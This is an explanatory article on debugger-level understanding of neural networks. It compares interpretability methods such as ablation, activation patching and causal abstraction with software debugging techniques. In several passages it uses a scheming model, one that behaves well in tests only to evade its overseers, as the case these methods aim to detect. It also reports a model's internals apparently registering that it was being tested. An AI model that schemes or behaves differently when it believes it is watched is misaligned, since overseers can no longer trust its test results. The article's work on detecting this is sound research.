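# Debugger-level understanding of neural networks: telling rival explanations of a mechanism apart

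## What is debugger-level understanding of a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, with no record of what each one is for, so researchers work backwards from them to an algorithm that a person can read, much as an engineer without the source code might take apart a compiled program. Debugger-level understanding is the most demanding version of that aim. It means knowing a network as well as a programmer with a debugger knows a running program. The comparison comes from *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao that gives his own opinion, not his team's.

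Debugger-level understanding is most clearly needed when two explanations of a behaviour predict the same outputs. Suppose a language model behaves well in every test its developers give it. It may be well-meaning, meaning that whatever produces its good conduct in the tests will keep producing it afterwards. Or it may be scheming, meaning that it pursues some other goal and behaves well only to get past its overseers. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the tests, so a thousand more tests of the same kind would not show which is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a check on behaviour can only separate mechanisms that behave differently under that check.

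Gao likens behavioural testing to debugging with print statements, which a programmer adds to a program to display values as it runs. Each run gives only a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the running program directly, which can expose many wrong assumptions at once, including ones he didn't know he was making. The scheming case is worse than this comparison suggests, because an experiment whose result both hypotheses predict gives no information for choosing between them, however often it is repeated.

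His other reason is that he expects artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, to look very different from current models, and he wants knowledge that will carry over. Someone who fixes broken software by flipping likely-sounding settings until it works can't tell when the fix will fail. A safety method that works for unknown reasons has the same problem. A researcher who knows why the method works can say which changes to the model would break it, or at least get a warning first. Gao supports this with the analogy, not an experiment, but there is a small experimental case in a model that counts brackets.

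Gao makes both points in defence of ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a network's computation fully, down to its parts and their connections. Pragmatic interpretability, by contrast, accepts partial understanding and judges methods by measured results on useful tasks. The interpretability company Goodfire, in its essay *on optimism for interpretability*, also asks for tools that give a debugger's view of a model's variables and trace problematic behaviour back to specific parts of the model and sets of training data.

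### What there is to look at inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are numbers it computes anew for each input. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory.

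At each token's position, the network keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Much of this vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer reads from the list and adds the result of its computation back in. Attention heads move information between positions. A head scores how well each earlier position matches the current one, then copies over a mixture of their information, weighted by those scores. The other main component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. Its units, called neurons, each take a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, apply a simple nonlinear function and write the result back.

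Most neurons can't be inspected like named variables, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the information a researcher wants is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore describe networks in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, which is a fixed pattern across many units that can be present more or less strongly. The leading hypothesis about why neurons are so hard to read is superposition, the idea that the network stores more features than it has units, so the features have to overlap.

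A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an unusually clear example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections, and then studied how one of these models closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron in an early MLP layer is positive at any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. However, its main components have 41 connections to the rest of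 the network, so the account covers only what they do when closing strings.

Researchers test such claims by interfering with the network. Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. If the behaviour suffers, it depended on that part. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, two snippets of code might differ only in whether a string opens with a single or a double quote. Researchers run the model on both, copy the quote-type activation from the double-quote run into the single-quote run, and let the computation continue. If the model now closes the single-quoted string with a double quote, the copied activation carried the information about which mark to use, at least for these inputs.

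### The standard as two tests

Gao concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but he proposes ways to measure progress towards it. Two of these measures serve as a working standard.

The first concerns features. A researcher writes an explanation of when each feature is active. A person or, in practice, another language model then uses only that explanation to predict the feature's activation on a given text. The researcher replaces the real activations in the network with these predictions. If the explanations are right and complete, the network should perform as well as before.

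Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran a test of this kind on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They first replaced the layer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to give the same outputs using units that are easier to interpret. It has 32,768 units, and only 32 are active at a time. One language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each unit, and another used that sentence to predict how strongly the unit would respond. When these predictions replaced the real activations of every unit, the network did about as badly as when the layer's output was set to zero. Its loss, the penalty for poor next-token predictions, matched that of a Pythia model that had seen 10 to 15 per cent of its training data. The transcoder caused part of this damage, since using it without simulated units already raised the loss to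 that of a model that had seen about 25 per cent of its data.

The explanations failed because they produced too many false alarms. With 32,768 units, an explanation that rightly rules out 99 per cent of the inactive ones still produces some 320 false alarms for 32 real activations. The actual explanations ruled out around 80 per cent, which means more than 6,000 false alarms. Paulo and Belrose could suppress many of these by recalibrating the predictions, but they lost true activations too. With a better-informed calibration, the rewritten model did beat the zeroed one, so the result is evidence against short automatic explanations from the models of early 2025, and much weaker evidence against the idea that the units have an explanation at all.

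The second test is whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, so that the behaviour survives when everything else is removed, and necessary, so that the behaviour fails without it. Gao and colleagues checked both on simple coding tasks. The model still did the task when they froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation, but performance collapsed when they deleted only the few nodes in the circuit. They took the averages over the whole training distribution, which makes the test harder to pass, because averages over the task's own examples would preserve whatever those examples have in common. They think full confidence would still require some variant of causal scrubbing, a stricter procedure that swaps activations the explanation treats as equivalent.

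Gao admits in his post that the strongest metrics researchers can devise for tests like these give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". He doesn't name the metrics or the experiments behind this claim, so it is best read as an insider's judgement of the field in December 2025. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review from the month before, lists the lack of accepted measures of faithfulness and completeness among the field's main problems. Without such measures, the judgement is hard to check from outside.

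Taken at face value, a score of zero for every existing method means that none of them delivers debugger-level understanding, and that a developer who claimed to have ruled out scheming with one would be overclaiming. Researchers may still know something about the insides of networks, because a mostly correct explanation can score zero on a strict enough test, as the arithmetic of false alarms shows. A test on which everything scores zero cannot be used to tell a good method from a useless one, so Gao wants to start with weaker metrics and strengthen them step by step. He also sees an incentive problem, since a researcher who adopts a stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one.

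A field would score zero whether it was young or attempting the impossible, so the zero isn't evidence that the goal is within reach either. Gao concedes that full understanding may not be possible, and Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models do complex things in ways that can't be described simply. Researchers disagree about whether to pursue the goal at all.

### Describing, locating, predicting and explaining

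Four kinds of claim are easily confused in this literature. A description relates an activation to something, such as quotation marks. A localization identifies the nodes without which the model cannot produce a behaviour, such as closing a string. A prediction states what a unit, or the whole model, will do on an input nobody has tried. An explanation states which parts carry which information and how they combine to produce the behaviour, so it also implies what will happen when somebody interferes with those parts.

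A description can contain enough detail to identify an activation without correctly explaining it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into English and a second copy to turn the English back into an activation. The round trip recovers 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, but the training objective does not require the English to be true, and some of it is false. Given a passage about a dynasty, for example, the English may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can contain enough to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result from the researcher Chalnev. Descriptions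 from a similar system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple classifiers trained on the activations themselves were better at identifying what kind of thing the activations represented.

Locating a mechanism is also different from understanding it. Gao and colleagues used an algorithm to prune their models down to small circuits, and it then took about a researcher-day per circuit to clean up the result and work out what the remaining nodes were doing. Accurate prediction doesn't establish understanding either, because a label that names something that merely accompanies a unit's real trigger can still predict the unit's activity well until the data change.

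Their explanation of the bracket-counting circuit let them predict when the model would fail. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. According to the explanation, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If so, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close it with one bracket, and a stray open bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested. Both failures occurred, and the dilution failure also occurred in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

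Nothing comparable exists yet for the kind of case that motivates the comparison with a debugger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their generated text sometimes described Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, as suspecting that it was being tested when the model had not said so. Such descriptions appeared more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to look realistic. Šekrst and Geld answer that an internal state that tracked only whether a prompt looks artificial would produce the same results. Telling the two explanations apart requires a case where they predict different results, such as a natural-looking conversation in which the model learns in some other way that it is being tested.

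## How do software debuggers find a fault, and what carries over to networks?

A debugger is a program that runs another program under the programmer's control. Programmers can set a breakpoint, which stops the program at a chosen line, and can add a condition so that it stops there only when, for example, a counter passes 100. A watchpoint stops the program when it accesses a chosen variable. While the program is stopped, programmers can read and change its variables, run only the next line (stepping), and look at the call stack, which lists the functions in progress and shows which function called each one. *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (Beller, Spruit and colleagues, 2018) points out that programmers still have to choose where to look and work out what the values mean.

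The computer scientist Andreas Zeller treats this remaining work as a kind of experimental science. The programmer forms a hypothesis about the cause of the failure, makes a prediction from it, tests the prediction with an experiment, and keeps or revises the hypothesis. Zeller's full procedure has seven steps, from noticing the problem to correcting it. Programmers may repeat three of them (find, focus, isolate) many times.

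Cleve and Zeller (2005), in *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, use a short C program that is supposed to sort numbers. Given 9, 8 and 7, it correctly prints 7 8 9, but given 11 and 14, it prints 0 11. One hypothesis is that the zero comes from the slot in memory just after the two input numbers. If so, changing that slot from 0 to 7 before the sort should put a 7 in the output where the 0 was. Cleve and Zeller made the change and got 7 11, so the slot does supply the unwanted number. But 7 11 is also wrong, because the sort shouldn't read that slot at all. That suggests a second hypothesis, that the program gives the sorting function the wrong length. It does, because the length also counts the program's own name, and subtracting one from it fixes the fault.

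The run on 9, 8 and 7 contains the same mistake, but the extra slot happened to hold 1961, which stayed at the end of the sorted list, past the part that the program prints. The output was right by luck, and someone who looked only at outputs would have counted it as evidence that the sort worked.

### Delta debugging on a failing input

Zeller automated much of the experimental work with a method he calls delta debugging, which narrows the difference between a run that fails and a run that doesn't. His main example, as Zeller explains in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (2002), is a ten-line C function that made version 2.95.2 of the GCC compiler crash. An empty file compiled without trouble, so something in those ten lines caused the crash. The method then tried inputs in between:

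| Test | What the compiler received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole function | Crash |
| 2 | An empty file | Compiles |
| 3 | The function with an empty body | Compiles |
| 4 | The same, with its two counters set up | Compiles |
| 5 | The same, with the loop added | Crash |
| 18 | The narrowed input, with "+ 1.0" in a multiplication | Crash |
| 19 | The same input without "+ 1.0" | Compiles |
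| 20 and 21 | The same input with only half of "+ 1.0" | Syntax error |

After test 5, the method could exclude everything outside the loop, since the inputs in tests 4 and 5 differ only by the loop. Tests 6 to 17 narrowed the search further within the loop. The search took 21 tests and about two seconds in total.

At every stage the algorithm keeps one passing input and one larger failing input. It divides the difference between them into parts, then tries adding a part to the passing input or removing one from the failing input. If the resulting input passes, it replaces the passing input, and if it fails, it replaces the failing one, so the difference shrinks either way. Zeller calls a test unresolved if it neither passes nor fails, as with the syntax errors in tests 20 and 21. When all the attempts at one size are unresolved, the algorithm divides the difference into smaller parts and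 tries again. It stops when it can't remove any single part from the difference and still have one passing and one failing input.

If every test clearly passes or fails, the search halves the difference each time, so a difference of *n* pieces takes at most about log₂ *n* tests. If nearly every test is unresolved, the search can take *n*² + 3*n* tests. For a thousand pieces, these limits are about ten tests and about a million. Zeller found that the number is far closer to the lower limit in practice, because inputs close to the two original ones rarely give unresolved results.

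### Copying the state of one run into another

Knowing that "+ 1.0" triggers the crash doesn't tell anyone how to fix the compiler, which has to be able to compile code that adds 1.0. Zeller therefore applied the same search to the compiler's memory. He ran GCC on two files that differed only by "+ 1.0", stopped both runs at the same point with an ordinary debugger, and listed the variables that differed. He then copied some values from the failing run into the passing run, let it continue, and checked whether it crashed.

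Halfway through the compilation, 871 items in memory differed. The first test copied 436 of them, and the compiler stopped with an error about its inconsistent state. Copying the other half worked no better. Smaller groups gave usable results, and after 44 tests one difference remained, an extra "plus" node in the tree the compiler builds to represent the code. Just before the crash, 1,224 items differed, and 15 tests reduced them to a single pointer. This pointer made one node of the tree its own grandchild, so the compiler looped until it crashed. These findings explain the failure as a chain in which the "+ 1.0" in the file led to the extra node, the extra node led to the loop in the tree, and the loop led to the crash.

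Activation patching is essentially the same operation on a network, and it shares a limitation with Zeller's method. Zeller notes that his method can identify a variable as a cause only if its value differs between the two runs. In the quotation-mark circuit from Gao and colleagues, one neuron detects that a string has opened, whether with a single or a double quote. Copying that neuron's activation from a double-quoted string to a single-quoted one should change very little, even though the circuit depends on the neuron. The comparison can reveal how the model selects the type of closing quote, but not how it detects that a string is open.

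When copying state from one run to another, it is easier to match the two runs in a network than in a program. Two runs of a program can lay out their memory differently, so an address from one run may mean nothing in the other. Zeller had to map each run's memory and match the two maps before he could copy anything safely. A network has the same units in every run, so if two prompts line up token by token, every activation in one run has an obvious counterpart in the other.

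Interpreting the result is harder. When Zeller copied an incompatible set of values, the compiler usually stopped with an error, and the algorithm discarded the test. A network has no such check. It computes next-token probabilities from any activations, including combinations that no real text would produce. A researcher may therefore get a normal-looking number from an experiment that Zeller's method would have discarded. Programs have a milder version of this problem, since copied state can interfere with the state already there. *Comparative Causality* (2013) presents a way to run the altered program that avoids this, and reports more precise results than earlier methods.

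Zeller also warns that when a large part of a program's state determines the outcome, his search may need many tests and still not narrow the difference much. His examples are numerical and cryptographic programs. A neural network is a numerical program, so a patching experiment may not isolate one responsible activation the way Zeller's search isolated one pointer in GCC.

### From a cause to the faulty line

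Even a correct chain of causes may not identify the mistake. Before the sorting program calls its sorting function, the number of arguments determines whether the failure occurs. From then on, the zero in the extra slot determines it. Cleve and Zeller call such a change a cause transition and argue that the code where it happens is a good place to look for the defect. Here the transition leads to the line that passes the wrong length. Their method finds these transitions by repeating the memory search at different points in the run.

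In GCC, the last transition was one step away from the defect. The compiler had rewritten (*a* + *b*) × *c* as *a* × *c* + *b* × *c*, but both copies of *c* referred to the same memory, which created the loop. The developers fixed it by making a real copy. According to Cleve and Zeller, a programmer starting from the last transition would have had to check two of 338,000 lines, although the diagnosis took about 12 hours to compute. The faulty lines ran only in the failing run and had no matching state to be compared with, so a programmer still had to get from the last transition to the defect.

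They also tested the method on 129 versions of seven small C programs, each version with one planted defect. A programmer who searched outwards from the transitions would have found the defect within the first tenth of the code in 26 per cent of the test runs, compared with 17 per cent for the best earlier method. In 45 per cent of the runs, every variant of the method left the programmer at least 40 per cent of the code to read, so GCC was an unusually good case.

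The experiments can show that a value causes a failure, but a person has to decide whether the value is wrong. A "plus" node in the compiler's tree and a node that is its own grandchild both cause the crash, but only the second is a mistake, since "+ 1.0" should produce a "plus" node. A programmer can tell them apart because they know what the compiler is meant to do, which is why Zeller writes that "the fault is in the eye of the beholder". Training gives a network a target for its outputs but usually no description of what its activations should be. A researcher who patches one layer after another may find where information about the quotation mark moves to the end of the string, but has no specification to check whether it should move there.

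### Ranking suspicious lines

Many methods of fault localisation don't intervene in the program at all. They only compare which lines ran in the tests that failed and in the tests that passed. The best-known of them, Tarantula, began as a way of colouring lines of code from red for suspicious to green for safe, which Jones, Harrold and Stasko introduced in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*. The score behind the colours is:

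$$\text{suspiciousness}(s) = \frac{\text{failed}(s)/F}{\text{failed}(s)/F + \text{passed}(s)/P}$$

Here failed(*s*) and passed(*s*) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that ran line *s*, and *F* and *P* are the total numbers of failing and passing tests. With 2 failing tests and 8 passing ones, a line that ran in both failures and 2 of the passes scores 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A line that ran in every test scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A line that ran only in failing tests scores 1. The programmer checks the lines in order from highest score to lowest.

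The formula can find a faulty line even when some passing tests run it. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, give the example of a program that should return the median of three numbers. Its faulty line ran in the one failing test and in one of the five passing tests, where the program still gave the right answer. The line scores 0.83, the highest in the program. A method that rules out every line run by a passing test would have missed the fault.

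On 122 of the faulty programs from the collection that Cleve and Zeller used, Tarantula led to the fault within the first tenth of the code in 56 per cent of cases, about twice the figure for cause transitions. It took about a minute or less per program, while cause transitions took from three minutes to more than two hours. The comparison isn't quite even, because Tarantula used every test available for each program, often several thousand, while cause transitions compare only one failing run with one passing run. Still, a simple count of which lines ran located faults better than a series of causal experiments. The count doesn't explain the failure, though, and a line can score highly just because it tends to run alongside the faulty one.

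The method can't rank the weights in an ordinary dense network. Every weight is used in every test, passing or failing, so they all score 0.5. A researcher could try counting a unit as having run only when it is strongly active. The transcoder that Paulo and Belrose studied would suit this better than most, because few of its units are active at a time. The result would be a ranked list of units, and someone would still have to work out what each one does.

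The scheming example has a more basic problem, which is that the model may have behaved well in every test. There would then be no failing runs to count, and every part of the model would score 0 under Jones and Harrold's convention for dividing by zero. Delta debugging couldn't start either, because it needs a failing run. Both methods explain observed failures, but a developer worried about scheming wants to know about a failure that hasn't happened yet.

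### Do these tools help programmers?

The scores above depend on the assumption that a programmer reads down the list and recognises the fault on reaching it. Parnin and Orso tested this with 34 graduate students in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011). The students had to fix a fault in a Tetris game that made square blocks rise when the player rotated them, and another in a library for reading XML files. In the main experiment, 24 of the students each had a ranked list from Tarantula for one task and only an ordinary debugger for the other.

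Overall, the list made no significant difference to speed on either task. The ten strongest students did fix Tetris faster with it, averaging just under 9 minutes compared with about 14 and a half without it, but they showed no clear gain on the harder XML task. For some of the other ten students, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty line up or down the list. Moving it from 7th place to 35th in Tetris didn't significantly slow the students down, and moving it from 83rd to 16th in the XML task didn't speed them up. With only about five students in each group, only a large effect would have shown up.

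Of the ten students in the main experiment who clicked on the faulty line, only one then stopped using the tool. The others carried on for another ten minutes on average. Students also jumped around the list according to their own guesses about the cause, and many asked for the values of variables or an explanation of why a line was on the list. The list did seem to have one benefit. Several students without it changed the code that rotates the blocks so that the symptom went away, but left the real mistake in place. None of the students who used the list to fix the fault did this.

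A tool that answers questions about causes has done better. Parnin and Orso describe a study of the Whyline, which lets a programmer click on something on the screen and ask, for example, why a rectangle is blue. The tool shows the code responsible, and the programmer can then ask about that code. The study had 20 participants and used two real faults in a program of 150,000 lines. Participants with the Whyline finished twice as fast as those with only a traditional debugger. These studies are small, but together they suggest that programmers need help understanding a fault at least as much as they need help locating it. An interpretability tool that lists the most important units of a network would probably leave its users in much the same position as the students with the ranked list.

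Debuggers get less use than Gao's comparison might suggest. Beller and colleagues surveyed 176 developers and recorded how 458 developers used their programming environments. In the survey, 81 per cent said they used the built-in debugger and 72 per cent print statements. In the recordings, developers didn't start the debugger in 91 per cent of sessions, and it accounted for less than 14 per cent of their time. The figures show that many programmers get by with less than a debugger, but not that debuggers are useless, since many of the sessions without one may have involved no fault to look for.

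Print statements work as well as they do partly because they can display internal variables, chosen by name, at a point in code that the programmer can read. An ordinary behavioural test of a language model shows only the model's output. Behavioural testing is therefore weaker than debugging with print statements, and Gao's comparison, if anything, overstates its power.

### A chip whose workings were already known

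Full access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding, even when the system is far smaller than a language model. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, performs an operation such as adding two stored numbers, and repeats. Because engineers know exactly how it works, Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods would lead a researcher to the right explanation.

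Jonas and Kording worked with a simulation of a chip that reproduces the state of every transistor and wire accurately enough to run old video games. They had a complete wiring diagram and perfect measurements, and they could change anything. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several apparent types, some with recognisable jobs such as storing values. Yet the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording judged that the analysis fell far short of explaining how the chip works.

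They also removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected one or two games. These transistors belong to simple components, such as circuits that add numbers, which one game needs and another doesn't. A researcher who didn't know the chip might have concluded that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

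Removing transistors is ablation, and the same mistake is easy to make with a network. If deleting a unit ruins a model's answers about history and leaves its arithmetic intact, the unit may store historical facts, or it may do some general job that answering the history questions happened to require. Ablation alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Jonas and Kording are less discouraging about more precise experiments. They chose to test the chip only through games, each of which makes it do many things at once, much as neuroscientists have to study animals whose behaviour engages many processes. They say that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Researchers who study networks can design similarly narrow inputs, such as two snippets of code that differ only in a quotation mark. Jonas and Kording also recommend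 trying methods on systems whose workings are known before relying on them elsewhere. The idea of a Donkey Kong transistor might have looked like a discovery if there had been no known answer to compare it with.

### What carries over

In the 2002 talk *Why does my program fail?*, Zeller contrasted programs with the usual subjects of diagnosis, where measurements and experiments are expensive. A programmer can examine any part of a program and repeat experiments easily, and researchers can do the same with a network whose weights they have. Exact repetition may even be easier with a network than with a program. A program that does several things at once can fail on one run and pass on the next because the order of events has changed, so *Isolating Failure-Inducing Thread Schedules* (Choi and Zeller, 2002) recommends recording that order and replaying it. A network with fixed weights does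 the same calculation each time it receives the same tokens, apart from small rounding differences. Chance enters mainly when software picks each next token from the model's probabilities, and researchers can record those choices.

Most of what programs have and networks lack comes from the program's authors, who choose names, divide the program into parts with separate jobs, and have an idea of what it should do.

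| What debugging relies on | In a program | In a neural network | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full read access | The debugger can display any variable | Researchers can record every weight and activation | Yes |
| Full write access | Programmers can change a variable and continue the run | Researchers can ablate or patch any activation | Yes, but no error message warns of an impossible state |
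| Exact replay | Programmers repeat the input and, where it matters, the order of events | Researchers repeat the tokens and any random choices | Yes, apart from small rounding differences |
| Named variables | The author chose names that hint at what each value means | Units have only numbers, and many respond to several unrelated things | No; researchers have to propose features and test them |
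| Modules | Functions usually have separate jobs and limited contact | Layers and heads share one residual stream, and their jobs can overlap | Only in part |
| A record of which parts ran | Each input uses only some of the lines | Each input uses every weight in a dense model | No |
| A specification | The author knows, at least roughly, what each part should do | Training sets a target for outputs and usually none for activations | No |
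| A discrete bug | A few wrong lines often cause the failure, and correcting them removes it | Many weights may each contribute a little, with none of them wrong on its own | Not in general |

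## Which experiment separates two hypotheses about a mechanism?

A network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, could compute *x* + *y* and then add *z*, or compute *y* + *z* and then add *x*. Both orders always give the same total, so correct answers can't show which one the network uses. But the intermediate sums differ, so a researcher who can find and change the intermediate sum can tell the two orders apart. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this task to introduce a method for testing claims about a network's internal steps.

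### What a hypothesis has to state

The hypothesis "it adds *x* and *y* first" is too vague to test because it doesn't say where in the network the sum is. A mechanistic hypothesis consists of a small causal model and a map from the model's variables to parts of the network. The causal model lists its variables, the values each can take, and a rule for calculating each variable from the others. The map, or alignment, assigns each variable its own group of network parts and gives a rule for reading the variable's value from their activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory in which an alignment may also leave parts of the network out, so a model with five variables can describe a network with millions of units.

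Hypothesis A is that the network calculates *x* + *y*, holds the result in a particular unit, and then adds *z*. Hypothesis B is that the same unit holds *y* + *z* and the network then adds *x*. Under either hypothesis, the network outputs the right total on every input.

Reading the unit might not show which sum it holds. Researchers often train a probe, a simple model, to recover some piece of information from the activations. If *x*, *y* and *z* tend to be large or small together in the data, a unit that holds *x* + *y* will also rise and fall with *y* + *z*, and a probe may find either sum. Geiger and colleagues also construct a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output.

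### Choosing the swap

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a prediction from a causal model. The researcher patches the unit's activation from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. They then work out what the causal model would output after the same replacement and compare that with the network's output.

With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, both hypotheses predict an answer of 12. Under hypothesis A, the unit carries over 4 + 5 = 9 from the source, and the network adds the 3 from the base. Under hypothesis B, the unit carries over 5 + 6 = 11, and the network adds the 1 from the base. The experiment can show that the unit matters, since the answer would stay at 6 if the unit were unused, but it can't distinguish A from B.

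Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) separates the hypotheses, because A still predicts 12 while B now predicts 5 + 9 + 1 = 15. The two predictions match whenever the source changes *x* and *z* by the same amount, which a researcher can work out before running any experiment.

A result of 12 would rule out B, but it wouldn't establish A. If the unit held *z* alone, the answer would be 1 + 2 + 9, which is also 12. The source (2, 4, 7) is better, because it raises the three numbers by 1, 2 and 4, and every combination of those gives a different total:

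| What the unit supplies to the output | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *x* | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| *y* | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| *z* | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 18 | 13 |

A researcher should first write down the rival hypotheses, then look for a swap for which they predict different results. Without rivals, patching mostly locates information. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, patched single MLP layers from a run on a vacuum cleaner sound into a run on a rain sound. Patching any one of the first three layers made their sound classifier output "vacuum cleaner". The experiment doesn't show whether those layers carry a pitch, a texture or something close to the final label.

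The same reasoning applies to a model that may be scheming. Suppose one hypothesis is that it behaves well only because a certain activation indicates that it is being tested. Researchers could copy that activation from an ordinary conversation into a test. If the hypothesis is right, the model should then behave worse, whereas a well-meaning model should behave as before. But a scheming model could also behave as before if the researchers had picked the wrong activation, so unchanged behaviour wouldn't rule out scheming. Similarly, a 6 in the table shows only that this unit doesn't matter.

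### From one swap to an accuracy score

One swap can refute a hypothesis but can't establish it. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. Geiger and colleagues require the network and the causal model to agree on all of them, and to agree again for the part of the network that is supposed to hold *z*. If they do, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that the two agree under corresponding interventions. In symbols:

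$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the causal model, *x* is now a whole input and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function *τ* translates the network's state into values of the model's variables, and *ω* translates the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the model.

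Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs on which the patched network gives the output the hypothesis predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathcal{L}_{s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{s}(b)\,\big]$$

*D* is the set of pairs, *b* is the base and *s* is the source. The subscript *s* means that the variable under test, or the part of the network aligned with it, takes its value from the source. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't.

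A network can answer every question correctly and still score below 100 per cent on a swap test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes two true-or-false inputs and correctly outputs whether both are true. The inputs have four possible combinations, which give 16 ordered pairs for each of the two variables, or 32 swaps. The network gives the predicted answer on 26 of them, or 81.25 per cent.

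The score also depends on which pairs go into it. If hypothesis A is true and the researcher picks digits at random, B still predicts the right answer on about 7 per cent of pairs by chance. If every source adds the same amount to all three numbers, as (4, 5, 6) does, B scores 100 per cent. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) explains that the score is an average over a chosen set of inputs and interventions, and that choosing a different set changes the claim. A hypothesis that scores well when each variable has a one-in-ten chance of being swapped may score badly when the chance is one in two.

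Asiaee also wants researchers to report a margin of error. His simplest formula gives a margin of five percentage points either way, at 95 per cent confidence, for about 740 randomly chosen pairs. That holds only if the researcher fixes the number of pairs in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin.

Scoring two hypotheses on the pairs where their predictions differ would be more informative for choosing between them than an overall average. Pairs on which they make the same prediction can only dilute the comparison.

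### Variables spread over many units

The three-number example assumes that one unit holds the intermediate sum, which is rarely true in a real network. A correct causal model can therefore fail the test because the researcher has aligned it with the wrong parts of the network.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) gives an example using a network with two hidden units. The network decides whether two inputs are both true by adding the two units and answering "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The obvious hypothesis is that each unit holds one of the inputs. If so, copying the first unit's value from a run on (true, true) into a run on (false, true) should make the network answer "true". The units are at 0.60 and 1.28 on (true, true), and at −0.34 and 0.94 on (false, true). After the copy, the sum is 0.60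 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false".

The causal model is fine, but the weights have rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit contains a mixture of both. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, each new coordinate holds exactly one input, and every swap of those coordinates gives the predicted answer.

In a larger network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search finds one by trial and correction:

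1. The researcher chooses a causal model, a place in the network, and the number of directions, *k*, that a variable may occupy there.
2. The method starts with an arbitrary set of *k* perpendicular directions in the activations.
3. It runs the network on a base and a source, and replaces the base activations along those directions with the source's, leaving everything else alone.
4. It compares the network's answer with the causal model's prediction, and adjusts the directions slightly to make the two agree more often.
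5. It repeats this over many pairs, without ever changing the network's weights.

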